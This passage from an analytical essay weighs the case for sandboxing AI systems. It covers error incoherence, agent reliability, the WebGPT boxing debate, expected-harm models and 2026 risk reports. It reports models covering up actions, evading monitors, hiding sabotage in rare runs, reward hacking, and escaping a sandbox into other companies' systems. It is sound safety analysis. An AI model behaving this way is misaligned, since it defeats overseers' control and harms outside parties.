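They also trained small models, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the models got larger, their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues conclude that these models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily. A treacherous turn requires roughly the opposite, a system that becomes very good at pursuing goals while its own goal is still wrong.

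The team expects accidents like those in industry to be more common than AI consistently pursuing a goal nobody gave it. In their blog post, they imagine an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the reactor melts down. Better reliability would prevent such an accident.

### Objections and replies

The most detailed criticism came from a blogger called RobertM, in *Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*. One of his objections is that error-incoherence measures the share of a model's error that comes from variance, not the size of the error. An old model with a squared bias of 8 and a variance of 2 has an error-incoherence of 20%. If its successor has a squared bias of 0.1 and a variance of 0.9, the figure rises to 90%, although both kinds of error have shrunk. A superintelligence that almost always got what it wanted could score as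 highly incoherent on the few occasions when it didn't.

Sohl-Dickstein replied that it is still better to have a model whose remaining error is mostly variance. If such a model pursued a goal it wasn't trained for, that goal would probably vary between copies and over time, so the bad behaviour would be less likely to accumulate. He made an exception for models trained directly towards a harmful goal. The reply has some force for plans that need many steps, but it assumes that bias is a sign of an unwanted goal.

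That is hard to justify, because bias depends on the target researchers choose. If the target for the model that outputs 2 and −2 equally often changes from 0 to 2, its squared bias rises from 0 to 4 while its variance stays at 4, so its error-incoherence falls from 1 to 0.5 although its behaviour is the same. In the multiple-choice tests, the target was the right answer, so a model that held the same misconception about chemistry every time would count as biased even if it had no unwanted goal. RobertM makes a similar complaint about the imitation experiment, where the small models had a large bias because they lacked ability, not because they were inclined to do something else.

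RobertM also says the paper basically assumes away systems that scheme. Sohl-Dickstein answers that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome its makers don't want. That is true of a schemer that acts on its aim in every run, but not of a cautious one. If good conduct scores 0 and sabotage scores 1, a system that sabotages a random 1% of its runs has an average output of 0.01, a squared bias of 0.0001 and a variance of 0.0099. Its error-incoherence is 99%, so this measure makes deliberate sabotage look almost entirely accidental. If the system instead waited for a cue that never appeared in the tests, the measure would record no error.

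The critics and the researchers now agree more about how much the results imply. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for parts of the first blog post, which he called sloppy, and the revised version makes clear that the measure concerns only the composition of errors. He still defends the paper, and considers the link between longer tasks and incoherent errors extremely robust and the link with model size complex. RobertM considers the evidence on size mixed at best. Sohl-Dickstein points out that two of the three comparisons in the paper's summary show more intelligent systems making more incoherent errors, but those two are the survey and the experiment with tiny models.

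David Johnston, who defended the paper in the comments on RobertM's post, gave probably the best argument for its relevance. If a system is very good at achieving things and has the wrong objective, it should fail consistently, because it can pursue that objective effectively and acting at random would rarely help. Inconsistent failures therefore count somewhat against the idea that abilities will outrun alignment. But Johnston draws only a very tentative conclusion from this. He regards the paper as "extremely weak evidence" that confusion will be a more common failing than scheming in far more capable systems.

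The study's age also weakens its evidence. Hägele and colleagues did the research in the summer of 2025, and developers have since released much stronger models. Sonnet 4's errors on a long task may not resemble those of a late-2026 model, which may find the same task easy.

The paper describes how the pattern could reverse. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into the gap between a model's behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and what the developers wanted. More capability should shrink variance and the first gap but does nothing to close the second, so they worry that badly specified objectives would come to dominate the error. They believe their own tasks had no serious problem of this kind. Reward hacking is an obvious example, and it has turned up repeatedly in tests of newer agents.

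### Agent reliability and "normal technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reach a similar view from a different argument. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet and rejects the picture of it as a separate species that may become superintelligent. They treat catastrophic misalignment as a speculative risk. Their later work with colleagues at Princeton focuses on agents that can do a job but not reliably, which is already a common problem.

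In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models attempted 165 general tasks involving browsing and file handling from the GAIA benchmark, and 26 customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They attempted each task five times. The team also reworded instructions, made tools fail and asked the models how confident they were.

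They measure reliability separately from accuracy. To measure consistency of outcome, they average (2*q* − 1)² over all tasks, where *q* is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task. An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36 on that task. One that fails every time scores 1, because its outcome is predictable.

Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose quickly, but overall reliability rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can attempt a task in more ways, and many models still did worse when given reworded instructions. The study covers only two benchmarks, with one agent setup for each, and includes no models from late 2026.

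These results weaken the argument from better accuracy even if accidents are the main danger. Accuracy measures how often a system fails, but the damage also depends on whether anyone can see a failure coming and how bad it is. In *New Paper*, their summary of the work, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think accuracy would have to reach between 99.9% and 99.999% to make the other factors irrelevant for agents that work alone where the stakes are high. They doubt that systems based on language models are on course to get there. They acknowledge that a straight line through their data would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold cut in unreliability to be as hard as the last.

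Narayanan and Kapoor have revised some of their views. In a May 2026 newsletter post with three colleagues, they acknowledged growing evidence that agents can work on some kinds of task for very long periods without getting stuck or confused. In September, after agents that OpenAI was testing got onto the internet and broke into another company's systems, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) published a longer reassessment, *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. In it, they admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions.

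They still see such incidents mainly as security failures, and note that the agents were bad at hiding their traces. But hundreds of agents had broken in to find out how they were being graded. Their shared pursuit of an unwanted end fits much better with the badly specified objectives that worried Hägele and colleagues than with random blunders.

Kapoor and Narayanan conclude that AI companies should do more containment. They argue that extra money would do more good spent on controlling agents than on aligning them, and that known control methods would have prevented the break-in. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes alignment as only one part of a broad set of defences. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, their opponents at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, dispute that control is enough without alignment and that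 calling a risk speculative justifies setting it aside. Neither position gives developers a reason to remove a sandbox because their models make fewer mistakes.

### Isolation as protection from accidents

Boxing was designed to contain an AI that works against its operators, but a sandbox also limits the damage from mistakes. In 2025 an AI assistant made by the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite this as a case of an agent that seemed capable in tests but failed in practice. It is hard to tell from the outside whether such an agent disregarded the instruction or failed to apply it, but a sandbox that gave the assistant access only to a copy of the database would have protected the original in either case.

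Princeton University's *RFC AI Agent Security*, a submission that draws on the same research, likewise stresses that agents cause harm even without adversaries. Sandboxes also make inconsistent errors easier to correct. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts reduced variance roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, but they consider this impractical for real-world actions, which people usually can't undo. People can undo actions in a sandbox, so a developer can, for example, let an agent attempt a database change five times on fresh copies, compare the results and apply only one that passes every check.

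Protection from accidents adds a term to the condition for worthwhile isolation. Let *A* be the expected loss from accidents that isolation would prevent. Isolation is then worthwhile when

*p* × *r* × *L* + *A* > *C*.

Evidence that a system makes fewer errors does count here, because fewer errors mean a lower *A*. Suppose a company's agent carries out 10,000 tasks a year and destroys something valuable in one task out of 2,000, at a cost of $20,000 each time. A sandbox that prevents 90% of the damage saves $90,000 a year, so it is worth having even if it costs $30,000 a year in lost usefulness. If the agent becomes ten times more reliable, the sandbox saves only $9,000 a year, and a company that cared only about accidents should remove it.

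The answer changes if the company also thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance each year that the agent is misaligned and causes $100 million in harm, and that the sandbox would halve that chance. This adds $50,000 to the value of isolation, which again exceeds the cost. These numbers are invented, and the misalignment risk is much harder to estimate than the accident rate. But they show how the same evidence can settle the question for one company and not for another.

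Evidence of greater reliability justifies relaxing a precaution only if it concerns the errors the precaution is meant to prevent. A model that gets better at looking up dates isn't necessarily less likely to delete a database. Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models break the rules of customer-service tasks much less often, which is more relevant, and a developer could reasonably relax some precautions in response. The average can still hide rare disasters, which is why they leave safety out of their overall reliability score. Heavier use can also cancel the gain. If the company in the example responds to the tenfold improvement by giving its agent ten times as many tasks of the same kind, it will have as many accidents as before.

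Accidents are also often easier to prevent. A copy of the data, a backup and an account without permission to delete will stop most blunders, because a blundering agent isn't trying to get around them. The stricter container that Babcock and colleagues specified adds little protection against accidents. A fall in the accident rate is therefore evidence mainly about the need for the precautions that are easiest to maintain.

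Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organizations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they move an agent from a sandboxed trial to real work, much as regulators certify aircraft. This is a sensible way to guard against accidents, provided the trial resembles the work, but it would not catch a treacherous turn. Rabanser and colleagues warn that an agent can be consistent, robust and well calibrated while it pursues goals its user doesn't share, and that people could use good scores to justify deploying it too early.

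Greater reliability also makes long harmful plans more feasible. Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, argues that the gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably is protecting people from an AI takeover for now. An improvement that lowers *A* can therefore raise *r*.

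## How the case for isolation changes as capability grows

A more capable system could do more harm with an internet connection, which makes isolation look more valuable. But such a system may also be better at escaping from a sandbox, or at doing harm from inside one, which makes isolation less valuable. In 2022, researchers argued about which effect matters more, in a debate that began with WebGPT, the OpenAI model that searched the web to answer questions.

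### The dispute over WebGPT

Jacob Hilton, who led the WebGPT project, discussed its purpose in the post *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* (2022). He considered the objection that such work would let AI "out of the box" by encouraging research on models that act on the outside world. He took the concern seriously but thought the case for it was weak. He argued that as AI becomes more capable, it needs less access to the outside world to cause harm by behaving in unintended ways. Only heavy restrictions would therefore make it meaningfully safer, and they would hinder research so much that they are hard to justify.

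Hilton preferred to assess the risks conservatively before each project and to monitor the models. He thought connecting the models could even help in the short term, because people would discover risks while the stakes were low and institutions would practice handling them.

He also considered the objection that there might be a period when AI could do serious damage but could not yet escape from a sandbox, and that a habit of connecting models would make that period more dangerous. He did not find this persuasive, though he said he would be interested in a stronger version. He did think developers should consider carefully before training models on tasks that require real side effects in the world.

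Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, criticized WebGPT in a discussion later that year because he expected it to encourage more reinforcement learning with a browser. Such training rewards a model for acting independently in a place where its actions can have permanent effects. He did not think that connecting GPT-3 to the internet was risky in itself.

Habryka said he could not understand Hilton's argument about access. If a capable model can do great harm with very little access, that seemed to him a reason to restrict access severely. He thought Hilton was refusing to do so because it would be inconvenient for his research. Habryka agreed that boxing has significant drawbacks but thought OpenAI should accept them. He also questioned whether only severe restrictions would help, since even moderate ones would make it harder for a model to understand the world well and give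 it fewer chances to learn to manipulate people.

Habryka thought the period that Hilton had set aside mattered most. He believed that many plans for aligning AI consisted of boxing systems that were not fully aligned and getting them to help with the research.

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, agreed with Hilton. He thought that keeping models off the internet gave up a lot of usefulness for a tiny gain in safety, and that a developer would do better with a slightly less capable model that was free to do more. In his view, a model smart enough to be dangerous with internet access would very probably be dangerous without it, and a developer who relied on isolation to contain such a model would be in an unstable position, where a single leak could be catastrophic. He also feared that a norm against internet access would mainly raise the level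 of ability at which people began to consider an AI dangerous.

Christiano also rejected Habryka's description of the main plan. He thought developers should build AI that would not attack them even if it had the chance, and should not build AI if they can't manage that. He accepted the principle of several layers of protection, but thought web access was a minor opportunity to attack compared with the others that a useful AI would need. He was not a neutral observer, since he had told people at OpenAI during the project's development that the case for risk was very weak.

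The two sides disagreed less about isolating models during training than about isolating finished ones. Habryka said much of his problem with WebGPT was that OpenAI had trained it on the live internet, and Christiano thought the most sensible forms of boxing concerned details of the training setup. Isolation during training may help produce an aligned system, whereas isolating a finished system is a precaution in case training has failed.

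Habryka was right that many more developers would connect their models to browsers, but it is hard to tell how much WebGPT contributed. Another participant pointed out that Facebook's AI researchers had published a language model with access to a search engine six months earlier, though that system had less freedom than WebGPT because its software only added search results to the conversation.

### Useful systems and the people who act for them

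Christiano's claim that a dangerous model would be dangerous even offline resembles an older argument by Yudkowsky and Soares. In *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, they grant that it is not hard to keep an AI from affecting the world, since its makers could bury the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and let nobody near them. The AI would then be safe but useless. People want a superintelligence to do things no human can, such as inventing new technology, and each invention is a way for the AI to affect the world.

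Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that can talk only to a woman called Alice. To build a technology that no human could have designed, she will almost certainly have to take many steps she does not fully understand. The AI can then, in effect, act in the world through her.

Yudkowsky and Soares think a clever enough AI could probably talk its way past any gatekeeper, but their argument does not depend on this. Even if Alice were immune to persuasion and never connected the AI to a network, she would still be carrying out its designs. They compare checking such a design to trying to understand a machine built by aliens who have a strong incentive to deceive.

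The argument is strongest for inventions that nobody can check. It is weaker for results that people can check, such as mathematical proofs, which a simple program can verify line by line however clever the system that found them. Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, says that checking a result is much easier than producing it in virtually every field. That may be too optimistic for designs from a hostile source. It is much easier for a chemist to test whether a new material is as strong as promised than to show that it will have no harmful effect in ten years.

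A developer can get some value from a well-isolated system by asking only for work that people can check, so usefulness and safety are less opposed than the example of the buried computers implies. But as systems become more capable, more of the extra value is likely to come from work that nobody can fully check. A developer who keeps such a system isolated must then either give up that work or accept the risk of using it.

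### A simple model

A few invented numbers can show how these considerations fit together. Suppose that a misaligned system would cause serious harm with probability *h* if it were connected to the outside world and *k* if it were isolated. The difference between them is the *r* of the earlier condition, so the value of isolation is

*p* × (*h* − *k*) × *L*,

where *p* is the chance that the system is misaligned and *L* is the size of the loss. The developer compares this value with *C*, the usefulness that isolation gives up. The model leaves out accidents, which can make a sandbox worthwhile even for a weak system.

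The table sets *p* at 0.01 and *L* at 1,000 for three systems. Harm and usefulness are in the same arbitrary units. The numbers are made up for illustration, and nobody knows the real values.

| System | *h* (connected) | *k* (isolated) | Value of isolation | Usefulness given up | Expected harm left in isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.009 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Middling | 0.5 | 0.05 | 4.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
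| Very strong | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 4 | 9 |

Isolation prevents nine tenths of the expected harm from the weak system, but that harm is very small to begin with. It prevents the same share of the expected harm from the moderately capable system, where the benefit is more than twice the cost. The very strong system is so good at evading isolation that isolating it prevents only about a twentieth of the expected harm, and costs more than isolating either of the others.

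With these numbers, isolation is most valuable at intermediate levels of capability, because *h* rises before *k* does. A system can do damage through an open connection some time before it can do the same damage from inside a sandbox. If it gained both abilities at the same time, isolation would never be worth much. If *k* stayed low however capable the system became, the value of isolation would keep growing.

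Connecting the very strong system is better than isolating it, but leaving it switched off may be better still. Its expected harm is 9 units in isolation and 9.5 when connected. Let *B* be the usefulness the system would provide when connected. Running it connected is better than leaving it off only if *B* is greater than 9.5. Running it isolated is better than leaving it off only if *B* is greater than 13, because isolation gives up 4 units of usefulness. If *B* is 8, the developer should leave the system off.

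By the same calculation, the middling system is worth running only if *B* is above 5 when it is connected, but isolating it lowers that threshold to 2.5. A good sandbox therefore lets a developer get some benefit from systems that would be too dangerous to connect, which is roughly the hope that Habryka saw in many alignment plans.

The verdict on isolating the very strong system also depends on the size of the loss, which may well be larger for a system that can do more. If *L* is 20,000 instead of 1,000, the value of isolation rises from 0.5 to

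0.01 × (0.95 − 0.9) × 20,000 = 10,

which is more than the cost of 4. The turning point is a loss of 8,000. Even a leaky box is worth having if what it occasionally prevents is bad enough.

But the larger loss makes running the system much harder to justify. The expected harm in isolation is now 180 units, so *B* would have to exceed 184. A developer who compared only the benefits and drawbacks of isolation would correctly choose it over an open connection, but might never ask whether to run the system at all.

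It also matters who bears the loss. Suppose the developer of the middling system would suffer only a tenth of the harm, and other people the rest. Isolation would then be worth 0.45 units to the developer, less than the 2 units it would give up. A self-interested company would therefore connect the system, even though isolation would be better for everyone taken together. Yudkowsky and Soares also describe pressure from competition. They expect that a company that kept its AI tightly constrained would lose control of the future to a more reckless competitor's AI.

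### What the writers disagree about

Hilton's argument is about how *r* varies with the strictness of the box. For example, the developer of the middling system might consider a mild restriction, such as read-only browsing, that reduces usefulness by 0.5 units. If this lowered the chance of harm only from 0.5 to 0.48, it would be worth 0.2 units, less than the usefulness lost, so the developer should not impose it. Severe restrictions would lower the chance much further, but Hilton thinks they would reduce usefulness too much.

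Habryka disagrees about the effect of mild restrictions. If read-only browsing lowered the chance of harm from 0.5 to 0.3, it would be worth 2 units, four times the loss it causes. Neither he nor Hilton offered measurements, and the effect probably differs between kinds of harm. Stopping a model from sending data out, for example, helps a lot against theft but very little against a misleading answer.

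Habryka also has a larger *L* in mind, since he warned that treating boxing as too burdensome could lead to human extinction. With a loss that large, Hilton's observation that severe restrictions are burdensome is a much weaker argument against them. A capable system needs less access to do harm, which is a reason to expect mild restrictions to fail but not a reason to reject severe ones, unless their burdens outweigh the harm they prevent.

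The model treats *p*, the chance of misalignment, as fixed, but Habryka thinks that reinforcement learning on the live internet could raise it. If such training raised *p* from 0.01 to 0.02, the expected harm from the connected middling system would rise from 5 units to 10. Disconnecting the system after training would not bring *p* back down. Isolation during training may therefore be worth more than the formula implies.

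Christiano compares a weaker, connected system with a stronger, isolated one. Suppose a model slightly weaker than the middling one has a 0.4 chance of causing harm when connected if it is misaligned. Its expected harm is 4 units, against only 0.5 for the isolated middling system, so the table does not support him. He would dispute the table's value for *k*. If isolation lowered the middling system's chance of harm only to 0.45, its expected harm would be 4.5 units, and the weaker, connected system would be safer.

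His advice also assumes that the developer would settle for the weaker model. A company that followed his advice on access but not on capability would have a strong model and an open connection, the most dangerous combination in the table. The advice better suits a company that has decided how much useful work it needs and can choose how to get it.

Yudkowsky and Soares think no degree of isolation can make *k* small for a superintelligent system while keeping *B* − *C*, the usefulness that remains in isolation, large. Burying the computers brings *k* close to zero but gives up all the usefulness, and acting on the system's inventions raises *k* back towards *h*. They also put *p* much higher than 0.01. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), their book argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI.

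If *p* were 0.5 and the loss 1,000, isolating the very strong system would be worth 25 units, well above its cost, but would still leave 450 units of expected harm. A high estimate of *p* is therefore a reason to isolate the system, but a much stronger reason not to build it. Christiano partly agrees. In his 2022 post, he says humanity would have very little chance of keeping control of its future if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

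### Learning from early failures

Hilton and Christiano had another reason for connecting weak models early. Christiano thought that examples of reward hacking in a successor to WebGPT would do almost no direct harm and would reduce later risk considerably, because researchers would learn from them and could point to them. He said his view would be very different if WebGPT accounted for more than a thousandth of the risk from OpenAI's activities.

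In the model, lessons of this kind lower *p* for later systems. Connecting the weak system creates 0.01 units of expected harm. If the developers learn enough from its failures to reduce the middling system's *p* from 0.01 to 0.009, the expected harm from connecting that system falls by 0.5 units. This reduction is fifty times the expected harm from connecting the weak system, so even a small lesson could justify the experiment.

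Habryka thought it reasonable to look for risky behaviour as early as possible, and preferred that such work be done sooner. But he wanted strong safeguards and a clear statement from the researchers that this kind of work should soon stop. He did not think the WebGPT team had provided either.

Many early failures appear without an open connection, as the cheating on AISI's simulated network showed. A developer should therefore count a lesson as a benefit of connection only if a sandbox could not have provided it. Some lessons do require a connection, because a model may behave differently when it recognizes a simulation, and the live web contains situations that no designer would think to include.

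It is harder to know whether the lessons apply to much stronger systems. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that developers will have to get alignment right on the first "critical" try, meaning the first time that failure would be irreversible. But he thinks they can learn beforehand by building small-scale models of alignment failures and testing methods for understanding what happens inside a system. He also thinks they can study in advance whether AI systems change their outward behaviour to deceive their programmers, the possibility behind the treacherous turn.

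He is optimistic about the science but not about the institutions. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure won't force them to solve it. Gains in accuracy are consistent with this worry. Companies have a strong reason to fix wrong answers because they lose customers over them, but a chatbot can sell well even if it would turn against its makers in circumstances that haven't yet arisen.

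Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, answers that people obviously learn something from earlier attempts, and the issue is whether they learn enough. One of his two examples of space probes is the Viking 1 lander, which NASA built to accept software updates by radio so that engineers could correct problems after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update to help with its ageing battery. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections.

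The Mars Observer, launched in 1992, shows the limits of testing. NASA lost contact with it after 330 days, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators' best guess was that fuel and oxidizer vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in the feed lines over eleven months without gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience from earlier probes and understood the chemistry very well, but no test on Earth had reproduced eleven months of those exact conditions.

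These examples show how a sandbox test can mislead. A system that behaves well in isolation has passed a test under conditions that will change when its developers connect it. If it is also more capable than any earlier system, that is a further change. If it could interfere with its own monitoring or shutdown, a single failure might also prevent its developers from correcting the next one.

The probes don't show how much will carry over from weaker AI systems to stronger ones. Several commenters on Yudkowsky's essay saw this as a disagreement about degree, which historical examples can't settle. One argued that engineers could have prevented the Viking error with more care before launch, so it wasn't a problem that only the real attempt could reveal. Another suggested that the answer depends on how the system fails. A system that schemes for power may allow no second attempt, but one that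 cheats on its tasks or acts confusedly usually will.

Christiano's view of how AI will develop gives more reason for hope than the probes do. He expects developers to keep training systems as their abilities gradually increase, so that each system differs only a little from the last. Lessons from one system would then be more likely to apply to the next. This gradual approach would help less if an important change came suddenly, such as a system becoming able to leave its sandbox between one test and the next.

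### What better alignment changes

A lower *p* reduces the expected harm from every system in the table, whether or not it is isolated. Suppose better training cut the chance of misalignment from 1% to 0.1%. For the middling system, expected harm when connected would fall from 5 units to 0.5, the same reduction that isolation achieves, but with no loss of usefulness. Isolation would then prevent only another 0.45 units of harm and would reduce usefulness by 2 units, so connecting the system would be reasonable.

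The difference is much larger for the very strong system. Isolation lowers its expected harm from 9.5 to 9, while the improvement in alignment lowers it to 0.95. These results fit Christiano's view that alignment matters far more than isolation once systems are capable enough to get around isolation. They also fit Habryka's view that isolation is valuable before then, unless the developer already has good reason to think *p* is low.

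If the loss *L* is 1,000, isolating the middling system stops being worthwhile when *p* falls below about 0.44%. For the very strong system the threshold is 8%, but it drops to 0.4% if *L* is 20,000. A developer who wants to stop isolating a system because *p* is low therefore has to tell whether *p* is one in a hundred or one in a thousand. No present method can measure a capable system's alignment that precisely.

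Some research on accuracy may help to lower *p*. Hilton wanted to build models that rarely state "negligent falsehoods", claims that are unacceptably likely to be false when the model should have been able to tell. He regarded these as failures of alignment because the model is capable of avoiding them. Other false statements are more often failures of ability. He provisionally aimed for 99.9% of a model's unhedged claims in ordinary use to be free of negligent falsehoods, and for nine out of ten AI researchers to be unable to elicit one within ten messages.

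Hilton saw work on truthfulness as practice for aligning much more capable systems, since it would require better human feedback and ways for AI to help people supervise other AI. If those methods carried over, the work would have reduced the danger that isolation is meant to address. Attaching a search engine to a finished model does much less to reduce that danger, since it mostly corrects errors the model could not have avoided by itself, and Hilton would not call those errors negligent.

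## A better-behaved model judged riskier, and a containment failure

Nobody can measure the chance that an AI system is misaligned, so developers have to estimate it. In April 2026 Anthropic published such an estimate for Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at hacking that the company offered it only to selected organizations. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) says that, of all the models the company had released, Mythos Preview was the best aligned, by a significant margin on nearly every measure, but probably also posed the greatest alignment-related risk.

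### Why the best-aligned model carried the most risk

Anthropic explains this with a comparison to mountaineering guides. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs in more remote places.

Anthropic's staff found Mythos Preview so reliable that they often gave it more access than earlier models and checked on it less. It was also much better at software engineering, and therefore at getting around restrictions. It rarely misbehaved, but when it did, it usually took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. Early versions sometimes seemed to cover up what they had done, though Anthropic's monitoring found such dishonesty in fewer than one in 500,000 of the model's responses.

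A model can behave better than its predecessor and still pose more risk. In an invented example, an older model does something reckless in one task out of 10,000, at an average cost of $100 per incident. Its successor does so in one task out of 50,000, but it is given more important work, so each incident costs an average of $1,000. The expected loss per task rises from one cent to two, and people will probably give the successor more tasks.

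Zvi Mowshowitz gives much the same explanation in *Claude Mythos*, adding that a more capable model will find new ways to go wrong. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* objects to the guide analogy because climbers choose to take the risk. It compares the public to passengers on a plane, with AI as the engine. The objection doesn't affect Anthropic's reasoning about the size of the risk, but it is a fair point about who bears it, since most of the people a misaligned model could harm never chose to take that risk.

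### Attempting harm and succeeding at it

The risk report considers the danger that an AI with powerful access inside an organization could tamper with the organization's systems or decisions and so make serious harm more likely later. It examines six ways this could happen. For example, the model might put hidden weaknesses into code, corrupt its successors' training data or copy its own parameters to an outside server.

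Anthropic excludes "honest mistakes" and deliberate misuse by people, so a wrong date in an answer doesn't count, and neither do most of the errors that search tools correct. But an action can count even if the model didn't intend to raise the risk. If the model got around a security rule to finish a task and left a permanent weakness behind, that would count, because the act itself was plainly undesirable.

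Harm occurs only if the model attempts it and succeeds. Anthropic estimates the likelihood of an attempt from evidence about the model's alignment, and separately estimates the likelihood of success from evidence about monitoring and security. Better alignment makes an attempt less likely, but greater ability makes success more likely, so the overall risk can rise or fall.

Anthropic also links the danger to reliability. It says serious harm would be very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and if people reviewed their work closely. The danger would be greater if models routinely did the work of senior technical staff with little oversight.

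One of the safeguards it lists is "limited trust in overall reliability". Anthropic's staff already check Mythos Preview's results for innocent errors, and those checks would also limit the damage if the model deliberately did poor work on safety research. On a project that is somebody's main priority, Anthropic expects such sabotage to be unlikely to lead to fundamentally wrong conclusions or make an experiment take more than four times as long. It expects this safeguard to weaken as models become more reliable. This conflicts with the fourth premise of the argument from better accuracy, because Anthropic is counting its model's errors as part of its protection.

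Isolation contributes fairly little to Anthropic's case. The company runs Mythos Preview's actions in sandboxes during training and testing, but says it may sometimes set these up wrongly, in ways the model could exploit. It increasingly uses the model to look for such faults, which works only if the model doesn't deliberately overlook them. For its most autonomous internal work, Anthropic uses either a sandbox or an automatic check that blocks dangerous actions, and it thinks the model could probably get past at least one of the two.

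Monitoring has weaknesses too. A tester from METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for reviewing the model's work afterwards, and the best strategy evaded it almost every time. Anthropic thinks Mythos Preview would be unlikely to find that strategy without being told about it. Anthropic judged the overall risk to be "very low, but higher than for previous models".

### What earlier models can show

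Part of this verdict depends on an inference from earlier models:

1. Models up to Claude Opus 4.6, the immediate predecessor of Mythos Preview, were too bad at concealment to hide a consistent harmful aim throughout heavy use.
2. If one of them had pursued such an aim, Anthropic would therefore have expected to see warning signs.
3. It saw none, so these models probably had no such aim.
4. Anthropic developed Mythos Preview in a broadly similar way, so it probably has none either.

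The first three steps partly answer the objection that good behaviour can never count as evidence against a hidden aim. Suppose, as before, that a developer starts with a 5% probability of a hidden aim, and that a harmless model has a 99% chance of a clean record. A clean record then lowers the probability of a hidden aim to about 0.5% if a model with such an aim had a 10% chance of producing that record, but only to 4.6% if it had a 90% chance.

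The fourth step is weaker because it applies the result to a different model. Anthropic gave it less weight than in earlier reports because the jump in capability from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview was larger than the jumps between previous releases. A method that produced no hidden aims in weaker models might produce them in a much stronger one. The stronger model might also hide them better, so its clean record would be less informative. Anthropic still counted the inference as "some evidence" because the parts of development that matter most for alignment had stayed similar.

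It also acknowledged an exception to the second step. A model might decide that it couldn't risk discovery, and so do nothing suspicious for months. Anthropic thinks its weaker models would have been very unlikely to adopt this strategy without some clumsier failure exposing them first.

The evidence on concealment is mixed. SHADE-Arena tests whether a model can carry out a secret side task without a monitor noticing. When models reasoned at length in writing, Mythos Preview succeeded 3.8% of the time, compared with about zero for earlier models. On some other tests, it did no better than Opus 4.6. Anthropic also found a training error that let the scoring software see the model's private reasoning in about 8% of training episodes. This could have taught the model to control what it writes in its reasoning, but Anthropic doesn't know whether it did.

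Anthropic tested its auditing by training a model to put faults into code only after several sessions that shared a memory file. The audit missed this behavior, but the monitoring system caught it. All earlier exercises of this kind had succeeded. An audit can miss a harmful tendency that appears only in unusual conditions, which is one reason Anthropic also relies on monitoring the model in real use.

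Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examines in a post Anthropic's claim that it would probably have detected a consistent harmful aim in Mythos Preview. Redwood says such assessments aren't yet critical, because models at this level seem unlikely to cause a catastrophe whatever the assessments find. If so, the "very low" risk rating could be right even if the inference from earlier models is weak. But this reassurance won't last as models become more capable. Anthropic says it would probably assign a higher risk to a much more capable model with the same tendencies, so its safety measures have to improve faster as capability grows.

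### From "very low" to "low"

In June 2026 Anthropic released a new model in two versions: Claude Mythos 5 for selected partners, and Claude Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, for general use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) is slightly inconsistent about their alignment risk. The summary calls it "low", while the detailed assessment leaves it at "very low, but higher than for models prior to Claude Mythos Preview". The new model was slightly more capable than Mythos Preview and slightly less well aligned. It didn't seem better at evading safeguards, but it showed more signs of detecting when it was being tested.

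General release meant the model might also undermine research at other AI developers or decisions within major governments. Anthropic thought governments would probably limit their use of the model, partly because AI models don't have a public reputation for high reliability. Further gains in accuracy would presumably weaken this protection as well.

In August Anthropic raised the rating to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). The system card for its next model, Claude Fable 5.1, attributes the change to greater uncertainty after companies disclosed incidents in cybersecurity tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* quotes the August risk report as saying that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating. Anthropic had become less sure of its conclusion but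 did not claim to have found a new hidden danger.

Anthropic had disclosed three such incidents of its own on July 30, and later found a fourth. In all four, Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during hacking exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a setup error had left the connection open. At first Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models often wrote that they were in a simulation. After a longer investigation, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing.

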